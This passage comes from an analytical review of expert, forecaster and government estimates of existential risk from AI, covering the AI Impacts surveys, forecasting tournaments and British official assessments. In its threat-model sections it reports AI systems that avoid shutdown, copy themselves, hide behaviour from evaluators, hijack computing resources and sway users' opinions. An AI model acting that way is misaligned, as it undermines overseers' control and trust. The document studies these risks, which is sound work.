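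But the same pattern returned in 2023, when both groups were at least four times as large: 47% gave at least 10% on the broad question and 51% on the narrow one. With groups of this size, chance would produce a gap of four points or more about one time in ten, so the wording may have had some effect as well. In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that people rated a deadly flood somewhere in North America as less likely than a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. A specific cause, such as losing control of AI, makes a disaster easier to imagine. If this affected the 2023 answers, it moved about four researchers in 100, which is much less than a doubling from 5% to 10% suggests.

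### The people who did not reply

About 15% of the researchers who received the 2023 invitation took part. If those who worry about extinction were more likely to reply, the results overstate how worried the field is. AI Impacts says that 15% is normal for a survey of this size, and cites a 2003 analysis that found a response rate of about 10% could be expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A survey with a normal response rate can still be biased, so the checks on who replied matter more.

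The results could be skewed if people who disliked the questions quit the survey. About 15% of those who opened it left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished, so few people quit when extinction came up. Dropout is a bigger concern for the 2022 survey, which more than a quarter of respondents didn't finish.

Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare 369 people who replied with 589 who did not. Women and people working in industry were each about two-thirds as common among those who replied as among those who did not. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part, but in this survey citations made little difference to the answers. Region made more difference. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the direct questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe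 and North America. People in Asia replied less often than average, and correcting for this would raise the overall estimate slightly. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents.

Respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5% on the direct questions. This is the best evidence that the survey did not mainly attract people worried about AI, because these respondents are unlikely to have taken part out of fear of extinction. Only about 10% of respondents had given the subject "a great deal" of thought, which sets a rough upper limit on the share who were AI safety specialists.

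AI Impacts concludes that it is "highly implausible" that researchers motivated by fear of extinction account for the median estimate of 5%. That seems right, but a fairly mild bias of some other kind could still mean that the median among everyone invited was below 5%. This would happen if slightly under 49% of the people who did not reply would have given an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of those who did reply. Even then, nearly half of the field would put the chance at 5% or more.

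Some sceptics refuse to take part on principle, as Hubert Dreyfus did with the Oxford poll. In 2024, AI Impacts sent non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had not taken part. Only twelve used it, and two objected to the consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. If a tenth of all non-respondents had refused for this reason and would have answered below 5%, while the rest resembled the people who replied, about 53% of everyone invited would still give at least 5%.

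### Wording, funding and forecasting skill

A question that gives human extinction as an example may suggest the idea to respondents. AI Impacts replies that half of the respondents had rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and that four different wordings produced similar medians. The similar medians show that the answers don't depend on one particular phrase. But all four wordings mention human extinction, so comparing them can't show what researchers would have said without a prompt.

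The survey's direct questions don't separate extinction from disempowerment. AI Impacts considers this one of the survey's weaknesses and thinks literal extinction may account for only a small part of the answers. Several respondents wrote comments about other outcomes, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. Headlines that researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction therefore overstate the survey's findings.

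Another worry is that people write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In a 2023 forecasting study, Ezra Karger and colleagues gave some college graduates examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the risk from AI were nearly a million times lower than those of people who had given a percentage. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who thought the chance was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, and that the many answers of 10% and above can't all be mistakes of this kind. It also notes that the respondents who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher numbers.

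These replies cover people who have a tiny probability in mind and round it badly, but not people who have no particular number in mind and use 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". A different format could draw a very different figure from the latter, and the heavy use of round numbers suggests that such respondents may be common.

Critics also point to the survey's funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both support work on risks from AI. Katja Grace answers that money for this kind of survey is easy to find, so she has little reason to please any funder. Much of the money goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on that and then add bias to please funders. Readers don't have to rely on her motives, because the team registered the 2023 survey and its analysis in advance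 and put the anonymised answers online, where others can recalculate the results. The choice of questions is harder to check, since a team with other interests might not have asked about extinction at all.

Grace and colleagues agree with their critics about the respondents' forecasting skill. Small changes in wording greatly altered the forecasts of AI progress. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would be until machines had a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task, and their combined answer was 17 years. The other half estimated the chance that this would happen within fixed numbers of years, and their answers put the 50% point 34 years away. Respondents also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. AI has improved at mathematics faster than they expected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before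 and After a Public Event* notes that by March 2026, AI systems were good enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Averaging many poor guesses can give a good estimate if the errors point in different directions. It can't remove an error that most people in the field share, and their view of mathematics may have been such an error. AI Impacts makes the more modest argument that the survey disproves the earlier claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. That conclusion doesn't depend on the researchers' forecasting skill, and it would hold even if there were considerable bias in who replied.

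### Surveys that did not ask for a probability

A 2025 University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues used open-ended questions, and about 3% of the researchers who took part named existential risk. That figure isn't directly comparable to the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, because it is the share of people who mentioned the risk, not the probability they gave it. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may still mention misinformation or unemployment first, because these seem more certain or closer.

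Answers to the AI Impacts survey fit this reading. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven dangers deserved over the next 30 years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The danger of a powerful AI system causing a catastrophe because its goals were badly set ranked seventh. More than half of those asked also thought that people's worries about future AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research.

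An open-ended question can show what people think of without a prompt, but not how likely they think something is if they don't mention it. They may think it impossible or unlikely, or may never have considered it. The London survey also has a larger problem with non-response. It had about 50% more respondents than the 2023 AI Impacts survey, but AI Impacts, which has an interest in the comparison, says that the London survey's response rate was 4% and that O'Donovan and colleagues reported no effort to measure the resulting bias.

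*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about the arguments over existential risk from AI. They fell into two broad camps, those who saw AI as a controllable tool and those who saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea at the centre of Bostrom's argument. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

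Sceptics might worry more if they read more about the danger, but worried people also have more reason to read about it, and both could be true. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern, with a median of 9% on the direct questions among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little. They also warn that the cause could run either way. Someone can also have thought hard about whether machines will seek power without knowing the philosophers' name for it. With 111 participants, Field's survey is better suited to finding explanations than to measuring how common each view is.

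The audience at the Harvard event of March 2026 answered the same question before and after hearing the arguments from Nate Soares, who also co-wrote the study. This gives some evidence of whether the arguments change people's estimates. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, eight kept the same estimate and two lowered theirs. So hearing the case from a committed advocate can raise concern among newcomers, at least in the short term. However, people in this audience who already knew more about the subject had not started with higher estimates.

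Two newer expert surveys are sometimes relevant to this debate, although neither measures the risk of extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 dangers over several rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the dangers more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. The examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Carlsmith estimates that Hurricane Katrina alone cost more than $100 billion. These percentages therefore can't be compared directly with the 5% long-run figure.

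The other survey, reported by Sandle (2026) in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, was about policy. More than half of the AI researchers in it favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% preferred faster progress. Opinion may have shifted in those three years, but the two questions differ too much to measure the change. People can also want a slowdown because they fear for jobs or elections, so the newer result doesn't give a probability of extinction.

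### Asking language models

In November 2026, Kauk included the first direct question from the 2023 survey, word for word, in a prompt to 241 language models from 33 developers. Their median estimate was 10%. Each response also included a 90% confidence interval and the most likely cause. Kauk repeated every query five times and tried every setting for how long a model reasons before it answers. The models' estimates varied far less than the researchers', with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points against 23. In 88% of responses, the main cause given was loss of control over AI.

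Kauk does not count this as 241 independent opinions, because the models have probably learned their answers from published polls and other human writing. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Developers also shape the opinions that models express, and may do so in similar ways. Kauk worries that people who consult these systems will believe in an expert consensus that doesn't exist.

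Some of the variation between models is harder to explain by copying. The more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from 7.0% for a typical model at the cheapest end to 13.2% at the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimate but raised the top of the range. Stronger models may have a better idea of what AI can do, but they may equally have absorbed more of what people write about the danger. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although their answers were closer together. Kauk suggests testing whether models still give similar estimates when developers keep published estimates out of the training data.

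## Forecasters and specialists compared, from 2022

The AI Impacts surveys collected quick answers from researchers with no record as forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, instead brought AI specialists together with superforecasters. Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-range questions. Both groups had months to forecast the main threats to humanity and try to persuade each other, with prizes on offer. At the end, the specialists still thought extinction by AI was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

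### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The experts covered several dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and only 32 specialised in AI. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) outlines the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then debated in separate teams. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and everyone debated again and submitted new individual forecasts.

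In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts.

| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
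| AI extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The expert medians come from only about 30 people. Neither definition covers disempowerment that people survive, so the experts' 3% isn't directly comparable to the 5% in the AI Impacts surveys.

The median extinction estimate is 18% of the median catastrophe estimate for superforecasters and 25% for experts. Dividing medians is imprecise, but these ratios suggest that the two groups roughly agreed on how often an AI catastrophe would kill nearly everyone. They disagreed much more about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

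Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%). But they thought AI was more likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share.

The institute could not wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts about extinction, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and earned more for predicting it well. People who scored well gave lower estimates of extinction by AI by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, a group of only five people.

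The superforecasters' higher scores would favour the low estimates if people who are good at reciprocal scoring were also more accurate about the distant future, but there is little evidence on that. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters outscored experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with one another, so they may have already known what the others would say.

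### What the argument changed

Participants with low estimates relied largely on practical arguments. They said that millions of people live in remote places, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt them down. People would also defend themselves, and AI might help defenders as well as attackers. Participants with higher estimates answered that an AI system could use engineered diseases or nuclear weapons, or attack supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. It could also kill people without hunting them down, by using up resources they need or cooling the planet to suit its own machinery.

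Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in these exchanges. They argue that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people seek confirmation of their existing beliefs when nobody will soon prove them wrong. They also note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

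The extreme long-range forecasts are weak evidence of bias, because someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100. The mistake about other people's views is harder to explain by that expectation.

Fatigue may also have played a part. The two groups met only after weeks of work and debated mostly in written comments. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Scott Alexander, in *The Extinction Tournament* on his blog Astral Codex Ten, suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions was too little to absorb them.

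### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

The institute tested that objection in April and May 2023 with a smaller, more intensive study. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the results. The study recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of them. The organisers chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't show how common either view is.

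Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read background material on the danger, and most attended question sessions with specialists. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, where they had to summarise each other's views.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or an economic or population collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because politicians and the public were taking the danger more seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe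 to an AI takeover, which would not count as a catastrophe if enough people and economic activity survived.

The groups also disagreed about disasters that would leave many survivors, not just about whether the last people on remote islands could be killed. Their median estimates of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years were 1% and 32%.

Participants and organisers also came up with about 250 possible "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. In Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says the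 sceptics gave this about a 1% chance. Such a finding would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned group would worry less if there were no such finding.

The answer to this question would shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%, on average across both possible answers, weighted by how likely each was. Other questions mattered mainly to one side. The concerned participants would respond most to progress in alignment research or a war between major powers, while the sceptics would respond most to lethal new technologies or real cases of AI seeking power harmfully. Economic growth and many measures of AI ability, two common subjects of debate, would not have changed either group's estimate much.

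The groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the median date by which they expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics.

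Sceptics gave a 30% chance, and concerned participants 40%, to a set of bad outcomes from AI within the next 1,000 years. This set included a halving of the population and a severe fall in human well-being, which the question about 2100 left out. Because Rosenberg and colleagues changed both the period and the outcomes, it isn't clear how much of the agreement came from each. The two groups may have disagreed largely about timing, but the sceptics may still have thought extinction very unlikely in any century.

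Of the explanations Karger considers for the gap, he sees better evidence for different long-run expectations and broader differences of outlook. He concludes that poor engagement and different expectations for the next few years do not explain it. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned participants also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. More debate might have helped, but Karger knows of no evidence that even 1,000 hours would have produced agreement.

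### How the short-range forecasts turned out

The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares the forecasts with the answers to the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had been settled by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants were no more accurate than simple formulas that assumed either no change or a continuation of the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though not enough to beat the trend formula.

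Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. Both groups also forecast results on three standard AI tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Across those tests and the Olympiad, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

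The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but they overestimated progress in green technology by more. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. For carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, the experts' median forecast was 60 times the true amount and the superforecasters' was 32 times. The experts' better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to expect fast technological change, rather than special knowledge of AI.

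The institute also checked whether participants who were more accurate on the tournament's short-range questions gave higher or lower estimates of existential risk. The correlations were close to zero for every long-term risk, so the scores currently give no grounds for arguing that more accurate forecasters are either more or less worried. This doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to such questions, because 38 outcomes give only a rough measure of anyone's skill, and the four AI results may all reflect one surprise about language models.

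People who underestimated AI progress may also have underestimated the danger, but by how much depends on how far their estimates relied on slow progress. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave 6%. The same people had earlier given extinction by AI a 0.225% and 2% chance, respectively. These figures are only roughly comparable because the later question did not specify AI as the cause of extinction. Still, assuming powerful AI raised the superforecasters' figure about fourfold and left it well below the experts'.

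### The expert panel and the 2026 forecasts

In the summer of 2025 the institute began questioning a larger and more varied group. *Introducing LEAP* describes the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts include economists, policy researchers and industry leaders as well as AI scientists.

By spring 2026, superforecasters and experts had nearly stopped disagreeing about the speed of progress. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly every non-physical job, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. If AGI does arrive, the median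 superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Since the previous summer, superforecasters had also raised their forecasts of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts had.

The survey of May and June 2026 was about disasters. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the institute reports forecasts for two scenarios of AI progress by 2030. AI is only a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) adds the experts' overall figures and the medians of four leading AI models. In all these forecasts, a catastrophe again means that at least about a tenth of humanity dies.

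| Median probability of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, overall | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts' 5% by 2100 is less than half of the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022. The institute recruited different people and asked slightly different questions, so the lower figure doesn't show that experts became less worried over those four years. The comparison suggests that estimates depend heavily on which experts are asked.

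Forecasters of all views wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective measures before one killed a tenth of humanity, as Carlsmith and Soares had disagreed about warning shots. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Superforecasters are therefore not simply less inclined to expect harm from AI.

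The models' higher figures are hard to interpret. One AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's test of forecasting skill in July 2026, but the models may be repeating published human estimates, as Kauk suspected of the much larger group he questioned. The models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%.

### Whether a good record carries over

Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that were resolved within two years. In one large comparison, the average question stayed open for 214 days. Rosenberg and colleagues cite research by Tetlock and others on forecasts up to 25 years ahead. In that research, experts still did better than a simple extrapolation from past frequencies on some kinds of question, but they were much less accurate than over periods of up to two years. A forecast for 2100 is about three times as far ahead and concerns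 an event with no precedent.

Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk. They argued that forecasters wait too long to learn whether they were right, and that short-term events that can stand in for the long-term ones are hard to find.

Forecasts of very small probabilities are also hard to test. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 0.38% chance, another gives each 3%, and none of them happens. That result is about 14 times as likely under the first forecaster's figure as under the second's, which is fairly good evidence for the first. But with a single disaster, such as extinction by AI, its absence favours the lower figure by only 1.03 to 1. Superforecasters would need a long record on rare events to show that their 0.38%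 is better than the experts' 3%, and no such record exists. Karger himself says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

Short-term questions also reward forecasters for assuming that little will change, which could fail badly when forecasting AI risk. The formula that assumed no change did well in the 2025 check partly because many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen. Forecasters who always assume continuity will have excellent records until something changes abruptly, and the AI results show how they can be wrong. However, most predictions of unprecedented disaster also turn out to be wrong. A good forecasting record is therefore some reason to trust a superforecaster's general judgement, but it can't justify the difference between 0.38% and 3%.

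The same problem affects AI forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that they now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers still need to learn how their performance declines on other kinds. Some critics go further and argue that probabilities of this sort are too unreliable to guide policy.

### What the specialists know

People who worry about extinction are more likely to study it, so a poll of those who study it is weak evidence about the risk. This self-selection affected the tournament. The organisers advertised it widely, including through *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a call on the online forum of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common. About 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

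The experts also gave higher estimates than the superforecasters for every other possible cause of extinction, including nuclear war and disease. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%. Part of the gap over AI may therefore come from a general disagreement about how fragile the world is, but this can't explain all of it, because the two groups were much further apart on AI than on the other dangers.

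Self-selection doesn't show that the specialists are wrong, since people may enter the field because the evidence is worrying. Groups with less reason to select themselves for worry offer a partial check, and their estimates were also higher than the superforecasters'. The AI Impacts respondents, few of whom work on safety, gave 5% for extinction or disempowerment. The varied experts on the 2026 panel gave 5% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with the superforecasters' 2.13% in 2022.

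Specialists have also been somewhat better at forecasting AI progress itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts came closer but still underestimated it.

This advantage matters less now that both groups expect powerful AI at about the same time. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the remaining dispute was partly about how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction. People who train and study such systems should know more about that than general forecasters. But the two groups also disagreed about how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond to the danger. Those questions depend at least as much on epidemiology, logistics and politics,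 in which machine learning experts may have no expertise.

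## The British government's first assessments, 2021 to 2024

The British government first published an assessment of the danger in September 2021, nine months before the forecasting tournament opened, and its early assessments give no probability. In the *National AI Strategy* (2021), ministers said they took seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" and the unforeseeable changes it would mean for Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" means misaligned.

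The statement comes near the end of a ten-year plan to make Britain "a global AI superpower". Most of the plan is about investment, skills, the spread of AI through the economy and rules that encourage innovation. The sentences straight after the statement are about deepfakes, disinformation and attacks on infrastructure. Earlier in the plan, officials noted that the promises of AI had been "about 20 years away" since the 1950s, and conceded that AGI might seem like science fiction. They added that concern about it was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field", but said the government would focus first on existing systems.

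A government can take a risk seriously without thinking it likely, so the statement is consistent with putting the danger at 0.1% or at 50%. The promises that came with it show more about how much priority the government gave the risk. The Office for AI, the unit then in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term risks. Officials would also work with defence and security staff and leading researchers to prevent catastrophic ones. The strategy divided its actions into those for the next three months, the next six months, and the next year and beyond, and put the work on catastrophic risks in the last group.

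### The advisers' paper of October 2023

Two years later, after the release of ChatGPT, the government invited other countries to a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. About a week before it opened, officials published a discussion paper and two supporting papers. The Government Office for Science wrote one of the supporting papers, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*. "Frontier AI" was the government's term for the most capable general-purpose models.

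The office concluded that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It also said that many experts saw this as "highly unlikely".

The first part is a judgement about the state of the evidence, and it is compatible with any probability above zero. The second part reports what other people thought, and the advisers did not say whether they agreed. The office attributed this view to "many" of its experts but didn't publish how many held it or how many disagreed. City AM's *No10*, a newspaper report from that week, attributed the "highly unlikely" judgement to experts inside the office, which made it sound like the official finding.

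The advisers gathered their material between April and September 2023 from published research and more than 50 experts. The people they thanked include Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academics in computer science, law, philosophy and medicine. When they asked when AGI might arrive, the answers ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never. The advisers did not claim that this group was representative, so its views on existential risk may not reflect those of experts in general.

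The advisers also cited expert surveys, including Michie's from 1973, Müller and Bostrom's, and the AI Impacts surveys of 2016 and 2022. They used these only for estimates of when human-level AI might arrive, and quoted none of the figures for extinction. They called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" and listed the weaknesses of expert surveys, such as small samples and selection bias. They also noted that many of the experts who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it.

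### Three conditions and the routes they leave out

According to the summary of the advisers' paper, an existential threat would require AI systems to outpace mitigations, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off.

AI could outpace mitigations, the safeguards and rules that people put in place, if dangerous abilities developed quickly or unexpectedly. The critical systems might be weapons or financial systems, and people might hand AI control of them without AI having to seize it. The harm could also be indirect, for instance if an AI system's actions started a war. A system might copy itself or move its code to other computers to avoid being switched off. It might also behave well in training but differently in use, so that its developers missed the problem. The advisers reported that experts disagreed about whether future systems could have reliable off switches.

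Like Carlsmith's six premises, these conditions suggest that a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. They fit a misaligned system that works against the people trying to stop it. However, the paper's main text applies the condition about switching off only to misalignment, and it describes two other routes to catastrophe. In one, a single company's model comes to control or underlie many key systems, which then fail in unexpected ways. In the other, people give AI more and more control over systems they don't fully understand, until they depend on it irreversibly. An AI system in that position wouldn't have to resist being switched off, because people would be too dependent on it to switch it off.

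Part of the argument also omits misuse. The summary lists it as a possible cause of an existential threat, but the matching sentence in the main text mentions only misaligned or inadequately controlled systems. Someone using AI to spread a disease might not need it to gain control of anything. The three conditions therefore fairly describe how one kind of catastrophe would have to unfold, but a reader who takes them as necessary for every kind will underestimate the danger.

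### Five scenarios for 2030

The advisers also wrote five scenarios so that officials could test policies against different futures. They based the scenarios on five uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

| Scenario | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source developers have built highly capable AI agents, which sometimes hijack data and computing power to finish a task. Terrorist groups are trying to develop biological weapons with them. |
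| AI disrupts the workforce | Large companies control capable but fairly narrow systems. These work as their operators expect, but unemployment and poverty are rising. |
| AI "Wild West" | Companies and states run many moderately capable systems. Fraud and other misuse are more than the authorities can handle. |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | A company has launched what it calls AGI. The system passed the agreed checks, but evaluators can't tell whether it is hiding something from them. |
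| AI disappoints | Progress has been slow, many businesses have struggled to use AI, and investors are looking elsewhere. |

None of the five scenarios ends in an existential catastrophe. "Advanced AI on a knife edge" comes closest, because some researchers in it fear that the new system could improve itself and trigger the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence. The advisers gave the scenarios no probabilities, so one alarming scenario out of five does not imply a 20% chance of that outcome. They deliberately left out new government policies. They also included no largely favourable future, because it would be a weak test of a policy.

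The Government Office for Science consulted more than 70 experts for its longer account, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). The paper acknowledges that the work was done quickly for the summit and may have missed some evidence. In 2026 the office replaced the scenarios with *AI Scenarios 2030*, which reports that the originals were nevertheless widely used across government.

### Loss of control in the companion paper

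The UK government's main discussion paper, *Frontier AI*, covers loss of control at greater length. It describes two ways this could happen and notes that the first would make the second easier.

The first is the gradual handover of decisions to AI that *Gradual Disempowerment* later described. Officials stressed that taking back control becomes harder as the economy depends more on AI systems. They compared this to climate change, which many people can see happening but still find hard to stop.

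In the second, AI systems themselves act to gain influence and reduce human control. They would need both a disposition to do this and enough ability to overcome countermeasures. The disposition could come from a malicious person's instructions or from an unintended goal, and officials cited Bostrom and Carlsmith on unintended goals. They also had some early evidence about ability. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that had a built-in opinion, and afterwards they were considerably more likely to share that opinion. Other researchers had found that AI agents could do some, but not all, of the tasks involved in copying themselves to new computers. Officials concluded that AI systems in 2023 were not capable enough to pose a significant risk of this kind.

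The officials' paper covers expert opinion more evenly than the advisers' summary, which mentions the experts who doubt the risk but not those who worry about it. Officials wrote that many experts thought losing control was very unlikely, and that "many experts" were concerned that it was a real possibility and could be permanent and catastrophic. As evidence of the concern, they cited Hinton, his fellow pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the statement on extinction that AI company heads and more than 100 professors had signed that May. As evidence of the doubts, they cited one magazine article. Both papers could be accurate, since a large field can include many people on each side.

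Officials said they had concentrated on evidence for risks, which limits the assessment's balance. Eight outside reviewers, including Bengio and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of extinction forecasts, commented on the assessment but did not endorse it. Officials called catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and argued for more research whatever its likelihood.

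### What "highly unlikely" means

British intelligence analysts express probabilities using a fixed list of phrases called the Probability Yardstick. According to the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), they use phrases because a figure such as 55% would look more precise than their evidence allows, and they share a scale because people otherwise understand the same phrase differently. The government's public notice *Defence Intelligence* explains why updates on the war in Ukraine contain expressions such as "realistic possibility".

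| Phrase | Approximate probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | More than 0%, up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

On this scale, "highly unlikely" means a probability of 10% to 20%. That range includes Ord's estimate of 10% and the 20% that the worried experts gave at the end of the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week debate. The 5% median in the AI Impacts surveys would be only a "remote chance". If the advisers were using the scale, the experts they described as doubtful put the danger two to four times as high as the typical AI researcher did.

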